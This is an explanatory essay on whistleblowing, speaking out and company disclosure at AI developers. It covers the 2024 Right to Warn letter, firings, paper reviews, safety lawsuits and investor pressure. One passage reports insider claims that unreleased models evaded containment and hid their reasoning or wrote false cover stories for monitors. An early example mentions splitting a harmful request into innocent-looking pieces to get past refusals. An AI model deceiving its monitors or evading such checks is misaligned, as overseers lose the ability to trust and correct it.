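# Fear of speaking out in the AI industry: money, reputation, whistleblowing and disclosure

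## Speaking out, whistleblowing and company disclosure in AI firms

Some people who work at AI companies are afraid to say publicly what they know or believe about the risks of the systems they build. Some report pressure from their employers to keep quiet, because a warning can hurt a company's image or its ability to raise money. The companies say they have legitimate secrets to keep. Most of the argument concerns a few developers, chiefly OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory).

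In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar et al., 2024), asking AI companies to let their staff criticise them over risk. The dispute continued in October 2026, when OpenAI fired three employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. They said the company had punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information.

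### Four things that can happen to a warning

Suppose a researcher tests a model a month before its release and comes to think its safeguards are weak. The model refuses to help with a cyberattack when she asks plainly, but helps when she splits the request into innocent-looking pieces.

She can raise the matter with her manager, who may order more tests, delay the release or tell her she is wrong, all without anyone outside the company learning about it. Whistleblowing means reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger in an organisation to someone inside or outside it who can act on the report, so telling a manager who has the power to stop the release counts.

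An employee can also report a concern to a regulator. This is a form of whistleblowing too, and the regulator may be able to compel the company to answer. A law may protect her from retaliation, depending on what she reports, to whom, and whether she reasonably believes it. Retaliation is punishment for making a report, such as dismissal, demotion, a lawsuit or loss of pay. A report with this legal protection is called a protected disclosure.

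Speaking out means stating a concern or opinion about AI risk in public, such as in an interview or a resignation post, whether or not the speaker alleges wrongdoing. Often an employee has no wrongdoing to allege, because a company can release a model with weak safeguards without breaking any law. Hilton and colleagues complained in 2024 that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

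The company can also publish the finding itself, in a safety report on the new model or in a filing to investors. This is company disclosure, which covers anything a company publishes or files, whether by choice or because a law requires it. The company chooses the wording, and usually the tests it describes, unless a law sets them.

Press coverage tends to treat these acts as the same. The newsletter Platformer called the signatories of the 2024 letter whistleblowers in the headline of *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (Platformer, 2024), then faulted them for giving few details. The one specific complaint it found in the accompanying news coverage came from Daniel Kokotajlo, who said some employees believed Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Platformer acknowledged that confidentiality agreements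 might explain why the charges seemed to lack substance. But the signatories did not use the letter to report a particular danger to anyone who could fix it. They were speaking out rather than whistleblowing, which is enough on its own to explain why they didn't provide the evidence expected of a whistleblower.

The signatories accepted that staff should first raise concerns through an anonymous process that reaches the board, regulators and an independent expert body, once an adequate one exists. Until then, they argued, staff should remain free to warn the public. On that reasoning, a company without a working internal channel is itself to blame if its staff go public.

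### What insiders can see

Anyone can test a model once it is on sale, but until then, or if the company never sells it, the evidence stays inside the company. In their letter, Hilton and colleagues listed what outsiders lack: information about what the systems can and cannot do, whether the protective measures are adequate, and how likely the company thinks different harms are. Companies then had only weak duties to share some of this with governments and none to share it with civil society. The law has since changed, notably through SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI (the most capable models), which covers published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblowers. Lawrence Lessig, the lawyer who advised the letter's signatories without charge, called employees "an important line of safety defense" in a remark quoted in TIME's June 2024 report on the letter.

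The gap between what insiders and outsiders know has widened as AI companies hold back stronger models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. They said that unreleased models were far more powerful than anything on the market and had proved difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. They also said that some of the models hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Staff were arguing over whether to keep future models for internal use only and whether to train new ones at all. Employees with direct knowledge feared that executives would put profit before safety.

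Outsiders can check very little of this because the sources are unnamed, the tests are unpublished, and the debates took place in private. The companies' answers are no easier to verify. OpenAI's spokesperson cited new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic's said the company had delayed training a recent model so it could improve security. Insiders can also be wrong. The researcher who found weak safeguards may not know that another team has built a filter that catches the split-up requests. Her warning is worth hearing because of her access, but outsiders still need the test results to judge it.

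### How the companies raise money and pay their staff

Training and running large models takes a lot of computing power, and AI companies pay for much of it with investors' money. In a private round, a company sells new shares to chosen investors at an agreed price, which implies a valuation for the whole company. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion in a round led by Altimeter Capital, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. The valuation included the new cash, so the investors received about 6.7 per cent of the company. At half the valuation, they would have received about 13.5 per cent for the same money, leaving the existing owners with a smaller share. OpenAI completed a $122 billion round in March 2026, and in November it reportedly raised another $11 billion at a valuation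 of $1.25 trillion, according to Deutscher (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*.

Some of the largest backers are also suppliers. At the same time as its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares on a stock exchange, Anthropic sold about $26.0 billion of shares privately to Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC (Anthropic, 2026). These firms make chips or rent out computing, so part of what they invest can come back to them as sales. Their shares belong to a class that ordinarily carries no vote. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which contains the prospectus describing the company and its risks to share buyers, says this class is held mainly by "strategic business partners". SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic files for IPO*), raised $75 billion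 in its own IPO in June 2026 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the filing as showing that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, out of $141 billion raised, and computing commitments of roughly $800 billion, about six times its cash. Customers will cover part of the difference, since Anthropic took in $16.8 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and had a positive cash flow in the first half of the year. If customer revenue falls short, the rest has to come from investors or lenders, whose terms will depend on what they think the company is worth.

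The staff's wealth depends on the same valuation. AI companies pay employees partly in equity, meaning shares or rights to shares, which usually vest (become the employee's own) over several years of work. A stock option is a right to buy a share later at a fixed price. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) summarises filings showing that Anthropic's employees held about 1.8 billion options, with an average price of $2.91, and over 1.1 billion other equity awards. At $83 a share, an option with that average price is worth about $80. The staff's total holding was worth nearly $250 billion, at a company with around 5,300 employees, and each $1 change in the share price changes that total by about $2.9 billion. Cameron cites an outside estimate that nearly every employee was a millionaire on paper.

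Employees find it harder to sell their shares while a company is private, because the shares have no open market. The main route is a tender offer, an organised sale in which staff may sell some of their shares. In August 2026 OpenAI was reported to have bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees at a valuation of $852 billion. The report, *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026) in the Chinese financial outlet 金融界, relies on unnamed people familiar with the deal. Two months earlier, Wilson's *AI liquidity* (2026) had put the amount cashed out by OpenAI and Anthropic staff at US$14 billion. Some employees prefer to wait, which leaves them with a stake in the next valuation. Anthropic's staff sold less in a tender offer earlier in 2026 than investors had reportedly been willing to buy, and 金融界 suggests that some expected a better price after an IPO.

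A public warning could therefore cost both the researcher and her employer money. If it scared investors, the company would have to sell a larger stake to buy the same number of chips, and her shares and her colleagues' would lose value. But a disaster after release would also hurt the share price, so owning shares gives an employee a reason to get the safeguards fixed, preferably without publicity. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its stockholders' financial interests against its stated mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. Hilton and colleagues doubted that such special corporate structures could overcome the financial incentive to avoid oversight.

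### Four grades of pressure

A company can have an incentive to silence people without pressuring anyone. Pressure comes in four levels, and each leaves a different kind of evidence.

| Grade | What the researcher meets | What would document it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written ban | A contract or policy that forbids her to reveal her results or to criticise the company | The text she signed |
| Threatened loss | A warning that she will lose her job, her bonus or her shares if she talks | The clause or message containing the threat, or penalties imposed on others |
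| Request to soften or seek approval | A manager who asks her to tone down a draft, delay it or clear it with the communications team | Emails, review rules, successive drafts |
| Self-censorship | No request from anybody; she stays quiet because of what she expects to follow | Her own account, in a survey or an interview |

A non-disclosure agreement bars someone from revealing confidential information, while a non-disparagement agreement bars criticism of the company, even if it is based on public facts or opinion. A researcher who has signed only a non-disclosure agreement may still say publicly that her company tests too little. OpenAI's exit agreements, which became a scandal in 2024, also restricted criticism.

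Contractual bans, managers' requests for gentler drafts and self-censorship each need their own evidence. A contract proves that a ban exists, but not that any manager asked for a gentler draft. In the survey behind *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026), workers said they kept safety concerns to themselves for fear of damage to their reputation. This is evidence of self-censorship, but it cannot establish that an employer demanded it. On the 2024 letter, all four signatories who then worked at OpenAI withheld their names, while six of the seven people who signed openly had left either the company whose conduct they knew best or another AI laboratory. That pattern fits fear of some kind, but it does not show whether the four had been threatened, had a contract in mind, or had drawn their own conclusions.

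### Reasons for silence, and the views that divide over them

Companies and their critics give three reasons why a researcher's warning might stay inside the company: fundraising, public relations, and confidentiality or security. The warning could lower the price of the next share sale. It could also embarrass the company before customers, voters and lawmakers, even when the company needs no new money. Publishing the details might expose trade secrets or show attackers how to get past the safeguards.

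All three motives can lead a company to say "do not publish this", but they predict different behaviour. A company worried about security should have little objection to a version without the technical recipe. If it also objects to that version, or to criticism that contains no secrets, it is more likely to be protecting its image. If the motive is fundraising, the pressure should be greater before a share sale than after it. Outsiders seldom have the drafts and dates needed to identify the motive, and a company's stated reason is only its own account. OpenAI defended the October 2026 firings by alleging a "breach of trust", as reported in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), while the researchers said they were punished for their views on safety. Both sides agree that the dismissals happened but dispute the reason.

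These reasons lead to three views of the pressure. The first is that companies silence warnings to protect money and reputation, as the signatories of the 2024 letter alleged. The second is that warnings bring companies money and favour. Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be courting the public and setting the terms of their own oversight, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reported that both chief executives had called for a slowdown that month, while OpenAI delayed its IPO. The third view is that companies may rightly control what staff say, because employees handle secrets that can do harm in the wrong hands. Each view can be right about different statements, since a company may welcome its chief executive's warning about AI in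 general and still suppress a researcher's finding about next month's product. Where the views conflict, the disagreement is about how contracts and equity affect staff, how common silence is where no contract requires it, which warnings the law protects, whether internal channels get problems fixed, and whether protections, rewards or compulsory company disclosure bring out more of what insiders know.

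## The view that companies silence warnings to protect money and reputation

Critics argue that AI companies benefit financially when outsiders know little about the risks of their products, and that the companies use contracts, reviews of research papers and the threat of dismissal to keep staff quiet. The best-known statement of this view is *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter published in June 2024. Eleven of its thirteen signatories worked or had worked at OpenAI, and the other two at Google DeepMind. Five former OpenAI employees signed by name: Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. So did Ramana Kumar, who had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and had previously worked at Anthropic. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

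### The argument of the 2024 letter

The signatories believed that AI could bring unprecedented benefits, but they also listed serious risks. These ranged from deeper inequality and manipulation to the loss of control over autonomous systems, which they thought could end in human extinction. The companies themselves had acknowledged these risks, as had governments and other experts. The signatories hoped that scientists, policymakers and the public could give enough guidance to reduce the risks.

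That guidance depends on what the companies know, and the signatories argued that nobody can rely on all of them to share it, because they have a financial incentive to avoid oversight. Until governments oversee the companies effectively, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. But broad confidentiality agreements prevented those employees from voicing concerns to anyone except the same companies that might be failing to deal with the problem. Some signatories also feared retaliation because others in the industry had faced it.

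Hilton and colleagues claimed that money gives companies a reason to avoid oversight and that contracts and fear of retaliation keep people silent. They did not say that a manager had told any of them to keep quiet for the sake of a funding round. Both claims can be true even if no executive has ever suppressed a warning in order to sell shares. Showing that an executive did so would take evidence from particular cases.

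Saunders described a less direct influence of money to TIME that month. He had joined OpenAI in 2021 hoping it would work on hard questions, such as how much power people keep once a machine can do their jobs. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, he said, those questions took "a backseat to releasing the next new shiny product". Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher who resigned in May 2024, had made a similar complaint about the company's safety culture. A company can neglect a warning without forbidding it. A manager with a launch date to meet may agree with the researcher who found weak safeguards and release the model anyway.

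The signatories asked advanced AI companies to commit to four principles:

- The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of it over risk, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with economic benefits that the critic has already earned.
- It will help set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns about risk to its board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
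- It will support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may raise such concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, provided they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
- It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

Most of this concerns opinions and reporting channels. The promise not to punish people for publishing confidential material goes much further, since it could cover the researcher's test results from the earlier example. The signatories accepted that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. They did not say who would decide that the other processes had failed, or how long an employee must wait for an answer. If a company disagrees with the researcher about the safeguards, it will probably also deny that it failed to act on her report.

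In response, OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, told the New York Times that the company was proud of its safety record, agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial", and would keep talking to governments and civil society. The statement, which TIME reprinted, contained no promise on any of the four principles. However, OpenAI had already said, after a news report about its exit agreements, that it would not take back equity from former employees who criticised it. Google DeepMind did not comment publicly on the letter. The sharpest reply came from Joshua Achiam, a research scientist at OpenAI, who wrote on X that safety work depends on colleagues trusting one another to keep confidences and that the letter had damaged that trust. He was speaking for himself, but companies later made the same objection when they defended their control over what staff say.

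### Google's review of "sensitive topics"

The best-documented case is older than the letter and comes from a company that had no need to raise money. In December 2020, Reuters journalists Paresh Dave and Jeffrey Dastin reported that Google had introduced a new procedure for checking its scientists' research (*Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'*, Insurance Journal, 2020). Researchers had to consult Google's legal, policy and public relations teams before starting work on certain subjects. These included face analysis, the sorting of people by race, gender or political affiliation, and bias in Google's own services. They also included China, the oil industry, religion, self-driving vehicles and systems that recommend content. Three employees said the policy had begun that June.

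Google already had a standard review that looked for problems such as disclosed trade secrets. Eight current and former employees told the journalists that the new check was added on top of that review, so a wish to keep secrets cannot explain it. Google gave reputation as one of its reasons, writing on an internal webpage that seemingly harmless projects were increasingly raising "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues".

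Google officials asked that at least three papers not cast the company's technology in a negative light. One was about the software that selects what people see on services such as YouTube. Shortly before publication, a senior manager told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", adding that this did not mean they should hide from the real challenges. A researcher later wrote to the reviewers that the authors had removed all references to Google products. An earlier draft had named YouTube and included concerns that such software could promote disinformation, discriminatory results and political polarisation. The published version says instead that the systems can promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content. It credits no Google researchers, and the journalists could not find out why.

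The other two changes were narrower. According to a source, researchers softened a reference to Google Translate's mistakes in a paper on understanding foreign languages after the company's reviewers asked them to. Another team had found that AI models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. The team exchanged more than 100 emails with reviewers and removed a passage explaining that such leaks might infringe copyright or break European privacy law. Google still published the technical finding, and a lawyer could have worked out the implications, but other readers lost the explanation of why it might matter to them.

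This evidence is strong for this subject because it includes internal webpages, drafts and correspondence as well as interviews. But the journalists had the "positive tone" message read to them, and the accounts of the translation and copyright changes came from unnamed sources. Google declined to comment. Margaret Mitchell, a senior scientist who spoke on the record, said that if the company blocked appropriate research for reasons other than good peer review, "we're getting into a serious problem of censorship". The manager's caveat supports a milder reading, that Google wanted a fairer balance. But the changes to the recommendation paper went further than that, because the draft's main concerns became benefits in the final text.

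Timnit Gebru's departure the same month is harder to interpret. She and Mitchell led a twelve-person AI ethics team at Google. Gebru had worked on a paper arguing that AI that imitates human language could disadvantage marginalised groups. She says Google ordered her not to publish the research and fired her after she questioned the order. Google said she had resigned and that it had accepted and sped up her resignation. Jeff Dean, a senior vice president, criticised the paper for dwelling on potential harms without discussing efforts to address them.

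An ordinary peer reviewer might make Dean's complaint, but so might a company protecting its image from a critical paper. The complaint resembles the request from the manager who wanted a positive tone, which makes Gebru's account more plausible but does not prove it. Insurance Journal notes that Reuters could not establish whether her paper had gone through the "sensitive topics" review. Dean conceded that Google's system for reviewing papers needed work, because too many checks "can become cumbersome".

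### Disputes over publication at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In October 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, objected to a paper co-written by Helen Toner, a member of the company's board who worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. *Decoding Intentions*, which she wrote with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels, dealt with how governments and companies can make their promises about AI believable. It compared OpenAI's release of ChatGPT unfavourably with Anthropic's decision to hold back an early version of Claude. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Altman had told colleagues in an email that he had reprimanded Toner. He considered the paper dangerous to the company, particularly while the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection regulator, was investigating OpenAI. Toner defended the paper as an academic analysis.

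The email is unusually direct evidence of motive because Altman stated the reason himself, to colleagues, at the time. He worried that criticism from a director would hurt the company's standing, above all with a regulator. The paper dealt with public events, so confidentiality was not at issue. Toner was a director, though, not an employee warning about an unreleased product. Directors of ordinary companies seldom criticise them in print, and many executives would have objected. But OpenAI's board governed a nonprofit whose mission was to make AI benefit humanity, so a director could reasonably think that comparing safety practices was part of her job.

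Google DeepMind tightened its control over research papers as competition grew. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former research scientists, reported that the lab had introduced stricter vetting and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers said the lab was most reluctant to release innovations that competitors could use, or results that made Google's Gemini model look worse than its rivals. DeepMind said it was updating its policies in a way that preserved its teams' ability to publish.

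The reasons for holding back these two kinds of paper differ. An innovation that helps a rival build a better model is an ordinary trade secret, and delaying its release need not hide any danger. A comparison in which Gemini does badly might contain nothing useful to a rival, and if it concerned safety, customers and regulators would want to see it. The six-month embargo fits the competitive motive, since a new technique loses much of its commercial value in that time. The claim about unflattering results depends on the former researchers' accounts. The newspaper also reported that DeepMind had stopped a paper on vulnerabilities in ChatGPT because it might look like an attack on a competitor, but a person close to the laboratory denied that DeepMind blocked papers on security flaws.

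In December 2025, Wired reported that four people familiar with the matter believed OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the harm AI could do to the economy. It also reported that at least two members of the company's economic research team had left partly for that reason. One of them, Tom Cunningham, had written in a parting message to colleagues that the team faced a growing tension between doing rigorous analysis and advocating for the company. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded internally that the company should not avoid hard subjects but that, as a leading AI developer, it also had to build solutions and take responsibility for outcomes. OpenAI said it had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist.

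Cunningham's message to his colleagues is better evidence than the unnamed sources because he put his name to it. He described a strain on the team's work, not an order to suppress a particular result. Kwon's reply can support either side. A company serious about solutions might well put fewer people on describing the problem, but one that disliked the findings could give the same explanation. To tell which it was, outsiders would need to know whether OpenAI had held back finished studies with bad news while releasing comparable ones with good news.

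### Two safety employees who sued after dismissal

The lawsuit that comes closest to connecting a safety dispute with fundraising is against Figure AI, a Californian start-up that builds humanoid robots. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, sued in a federal court in Northern California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He alleges that Figure dismissed his concerns because it wanted to get a robot to market quickly, and that it fired him days after he raised them with executives.

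His warnings were about physical injury. In impact tests, he says, the company's F.02 robot produced forces more than twenty times the human pain threshold and more than enough to fracture an adult's skull. During a malfunction, one robot allegedly cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door and narrowly missed an employee. He blew the whistle inside the company, reporting these dangers to Brett Adcock, the chief executive, and Kyle Edelberg, the chief engineer.

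Newsio's *Figure AI sued by whistleblower* (2025), a repost of CNBC's report, says that Figure asked Gruendel to present a "safety road map" to two prospective investors, who both later invested. Gruendel says he then warned executives not to downgrade the plan. He alleges that they "gutted" it the same month the investment round closed, and that this could be seen as defrauding the investors. The round valued Figure at $39 billion, fifteen times its valuation in early 2024. *'Skull-Cracking Force'* (2025), which also describes the complaint, adds that the company's leaders allegedly blocked several measures to reduce risk because these would have made the robot look less impressive to investors.

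In Gruendel's account, money affected safety at Figure in two ways. The first allegation, that a safety measure was blocked so that a demonstration would go well, fits the view that fundraising works against safety. In the second, a thorough safety road map helped to win the investment, and the company cut it once it had the money. If that is true, Figure had expected investors to value safety, and its reason for silence would have been to hide the change from them, not a fear that they dislike talk of danger. Neither allegation is about a manager forbidding a public warning.

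Figure denies the claims. On 2 September 2025 it told Gruendel that it was dismissing him because of a "change in business direction", which his lawyers call a pretext. After he sued, a spokesperson told CNBC that the company had fired him for poor performance and would discredit his "falsehoods" in court. The difference between these reasons helps his case, as does his account that a review on 29 July praised his growth and impact and that he had recently received a raise. Figure can point out that in June he publicly praised its "safety-forward approach" on LinkedIn, but that post was about the robot's battery and doesn't show that he had no concerns about its arms.

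His claims rest on California employment law. According to the law firm DDG's note *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), one of the statutes he relies on creates a rebuttable presumption of retaliation when an employer dismisses someone within 90 days of a complaint about working conditions. No court had tested any of his claims at trial by early December 2026, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026). Records of the road map, the investors' presentation and the dates of any changes should exist, so a trial could settle much of what he alleges.

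Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, came even closer in time to a large share sale, but its connection with money is weaker. Kim was an early hire in 2024 and rose to a leadership position within months. He says he repeatedly complained that the company's neglect of safety made it virtually certain to break the law, in ways ranging from encouraging discrimination to spreading weapons of mass destruction. In Kim's account, xAI's founder, Elon Musk, expected proper safety testing, but Kim's supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, rejected the safety measures Kim proposed. Kim alleges that Ba fired him abruptly in September 2025, just before he was due to present to company leaders on AI safety.

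Kim sued in a California state court in June 2026, three days before the planned IPO of SpaceX, xAI's parent company, according to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). The timing of the suit is not evidence of why Ba fired him nine months earlier. None of the allegations that Reuters described mentions investors. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests for comment. Kim's account also complicates a simple story of a company silencing its staff, because he says that the person at the top wanted the testing and a manager below him did not.

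### What investors asked of Anthropic's chief executive

Investors sometimes ask for less talk of danger. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, often speaks about the risks of AI. In an August 2026 profile for The Information, *How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic's Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley*, Cory Weinberg, Stephanie Palazzolo and Amir Efrati reported that some major money managers he would meet before the company's IPO wished he would "stop scaring everyone", in the words of one fund manager who had met with Anthropic. Some existing investors had also complained in private chats that his support for more regulation was hurting both Anthropic and the wider technology industry. They told the reporters that they had little influence over him.

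This is the clearest report of people with money wanting fewer warnings, and the existing investors gave a commercial reason. However, the investors were anonymous, and they complained about the chief executive's public statements. Weinberg and colleagues did not report that anyone at Anthropic had passed the complaints on to researchers or asked staff to say less.

Amodei seems to have resisted a push for more positive messaging. At a meeting with investors and advisers earlier in 2026, a director suggested a campaign to promote the benefits of AI, such as drug discovery. Amodei turned the idea down because "the stakes here are more existential", according to a person who was there. Anthropic later ran a television commercial that opened with dark images, including a row of tombstones. Nolan (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that when the company went public in November,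 it warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its prospectus. A prospectus has to cover risks, so this warning is weaker evidence of independence than the commercial.

Amodei could ignore the complaints while investors were competing to buy Anthropic's shares. Eric Ries, an entrepreneur who has advised him on governance, told Weinberg and colleagues that the company's need for expensive chips and data centres gives investors "tremendous power", because it has to keep them happy to go on raising money. He wondered what would happen when the share price fell. An employee is in a weaker position than Amodei because her managers can dismiss her. Pressure like the investors' might therefore work on a researcher even though it didn't change Amodei's behaviour. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety in September 2026, spoke against the company only after leaving.

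The same profile describes commercial pressure that did reach safety work, although it was about cost. Researchers feared that the Claude 4 models might be especially good at helping people develop biological weapons, so Anthropic built filters to detect such conversations. The filters were expensive to run and often flagged harmless conversations. The finance team openly complained that they were cutting into profit margins. Amodei insisted on keeping them, according to an unnamed source.

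### How often each reason appears

The table lists the reason someone gave for the pressure in each of these eight cases. "Reputation" includes a company's standing with regulators, and "confidentiality" includes keeping useful techniques from competitors.

| Case | Reason given | Who gave it, and the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google's review of sensitive topics, 2020 | Reputation, with ethical, regulatory and legal issues | Google, on an internal webpage |
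| Timnit Gebru's departure, 2020 | The paper left out efforts to reduce the harms | Google, in a public statement |
| Helen Toner's paper, 2023 | Reputation, during a regulator's investigation | Altman, in an email seen by a newspaper |
| Google DeepMind's vetting of papers, 2025 | Confidentiality and reputation | Current and former researchers, unnamed |
| OpenAI's economic research, 2025 | The company should build solutions as well as publish | An OpenAI executive, in an internal message |
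| Figure AI, 2025 | Money, for blocking safety measures; business direction and then performance, for the dismissal | Gruendel, in a court complaint, for money; the company for the rest |
| xAI, 2025 | None reported | Kim's court complaint, with no immediate company reply |
| Investors' complaints about Amodei, 2026 | Money | Existing investors, unnamed |

Reputation appears in three of the eight cases, money in two and confidentiality in one. The Google DeepMind case counts under both reputation and confidentiality. In the remaining three cases, the company gave a different reason or reporters recorded none. OpenAI's dismissal of three employees in October 2026 would add a second case for confidentiality, since the company accused them of mishandling sensitive information. All of these cases reached journalists or a court, so the count cannot show how common each motive is in the industry.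 Companies also have an incentive to cite confidentiality rather than reputation, because it sounds more respectable.

The evidence that companies silence warnings to protect their reputation is much stronger than the evidence that they do it to protect money. In the Google and Toner cases, the company or its chief executive put the concern about reputation in writing at the time. The two cases where money was the stated reason depend on an untested court complaint and anonymous investors, and neither involves an employee who wanted to warn the public. No named employee in any of the eight cases reports being told to keep quiet because a warning would hurt fundraising.

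A manager worried about a share sale might not mention it, or might say only that a paper would "damage the company". Altman's worry about a regulator could have included how investors would view the investigation. But executives may seldom think of funding when they object to a researcher's draft, and may care more about the next day's headlines. Google's case supports this second explanation, because the company applied pressure over tone while it was earning large profits and had no investors to win over.

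In 2019, OpenAI's safety team delayed a $1 billion investment from Microsoft by several months, a former leader of the company told Weinberg and colleagues. The team feared that GPT-3, which OpenAI had not yet trained, might outperform people at most tasks. This irritated colleagues who were eager to sell products. But the team had a powerful advocate in Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, and its members raised their objection privately with people who could delay the deal.

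## The view that warnings attract money, and the evidence from investors

Contrary to the 2024 letter's signatories, some critics of the AI companies think talk of danger helps a company raise money, so a chief executive who warns of human extinction is in effect advertising. Steve Dowling, a former technology executive who co-hosts the podcast Communication Breakdown, said in Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America*, "It's part fundraising, it's part justifying their existence." He added that the executives also wanted an audience and that there was probably a little ego in it. If the critics are right, companies have little reason to silence warnings of this kind.

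### How a warning could help a company

Investors in an AI company can't inspect its models to see how good they are. They discount boasts because every seller boasts, but a warning sounds like an admission. If the builders of a system say it could escape human control, an investor may conclude that it can also do a great deal of paid work, and that few companies should be trusted with the technology. Amodei has argued that the responsible course is to build the most powerful AI, with strong safeguards, before less careful competitors do. Anyone who accepts that argument has a reason to fund Anthropic. *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026) cites, in general terms, critics who objected that the company dwells on dystopian possibilities while presenting itself as the logical solution to them.

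Danger can also be a reason to buy AI, so a warning can double as a sales pitch to a defence ministry. Alex Karp, the chief executive of the software company Palantir, has warned that AI will severely disrupt society and has said that its military value makes the disruption worth bearing.

A warning might also lead to rules that favour large developers. Testing, audits and published safety plans cost a large developer a tiny part of its revenue, but they could use up much of a start-up's funding. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry bends regulation to serve its own interests. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was responding to an essay in which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described his fear of what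 the industry was building. Two years earlier, Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were stoking fear of human extinction to avoid competing with open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt.

Sacks and Ng had both invested in start-ups, which regulation might hurt, so their motives deserve the same scrutiny as Anthropic's. Amodei replied to Sacks that month that SB 53, the California law Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. This weakens the charge considerably, because a law written to crush small rivals would be unlikely to exempt them. It doesn't disprove the charge, since a company might still prefer rules it helped write to ones written by its opponents.

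Capture also requires lawmakers to act. In September 2026, when the companies' warnings were at their most urgent, they met "political intransigence in Washington", according to PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). If the warnings were meant to secure a convenient federal law, they had not yet worked. In October, Anthropic proposed its own AI safety bill. It included federal preemption (federal law overriding state laws), which the company had broadly opposed until then. A senior policy official at Anthropic later walked back parts of the bill. Critics could reasonably see the bill as the kind of rule an industry would choose for itself, but Anthropic said it opposed preemption unless rigorous federal regulations came with it.

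Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggested that how fast Anthropic and OpenAI were spending money might explain the calls for a slowdown better than safety did. A slowdown that bound every developer would let each of them spend less on training without falling behind. But Anthropic has already committed to buying hundreds of billions of dollars of computing, and it would still owe much of that money if it trained fewer models. A slowdown could also delay the products meant to pay for that computing.

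### The same warnings from people with nothing to sell

People warned about the dangers of advanced AI long before there were AI companies to profit from the warnings. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, said in a 1951 lecture that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned about machines that pursue a purpose other than the one their makers really want. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design still better machines, and said the benefits depended on its staying docile enough to control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* argued that such a machine could cause human extinction. OpenAI was founded in December 2015 and Anthropic in 2021.

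In May 2023 several hundred scientists and public figures signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority". Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it, and so did many academics with no AI company to promote. Geoffrey Hinton, who also signed, had resigned from Google that month to speak freely about the dangers.

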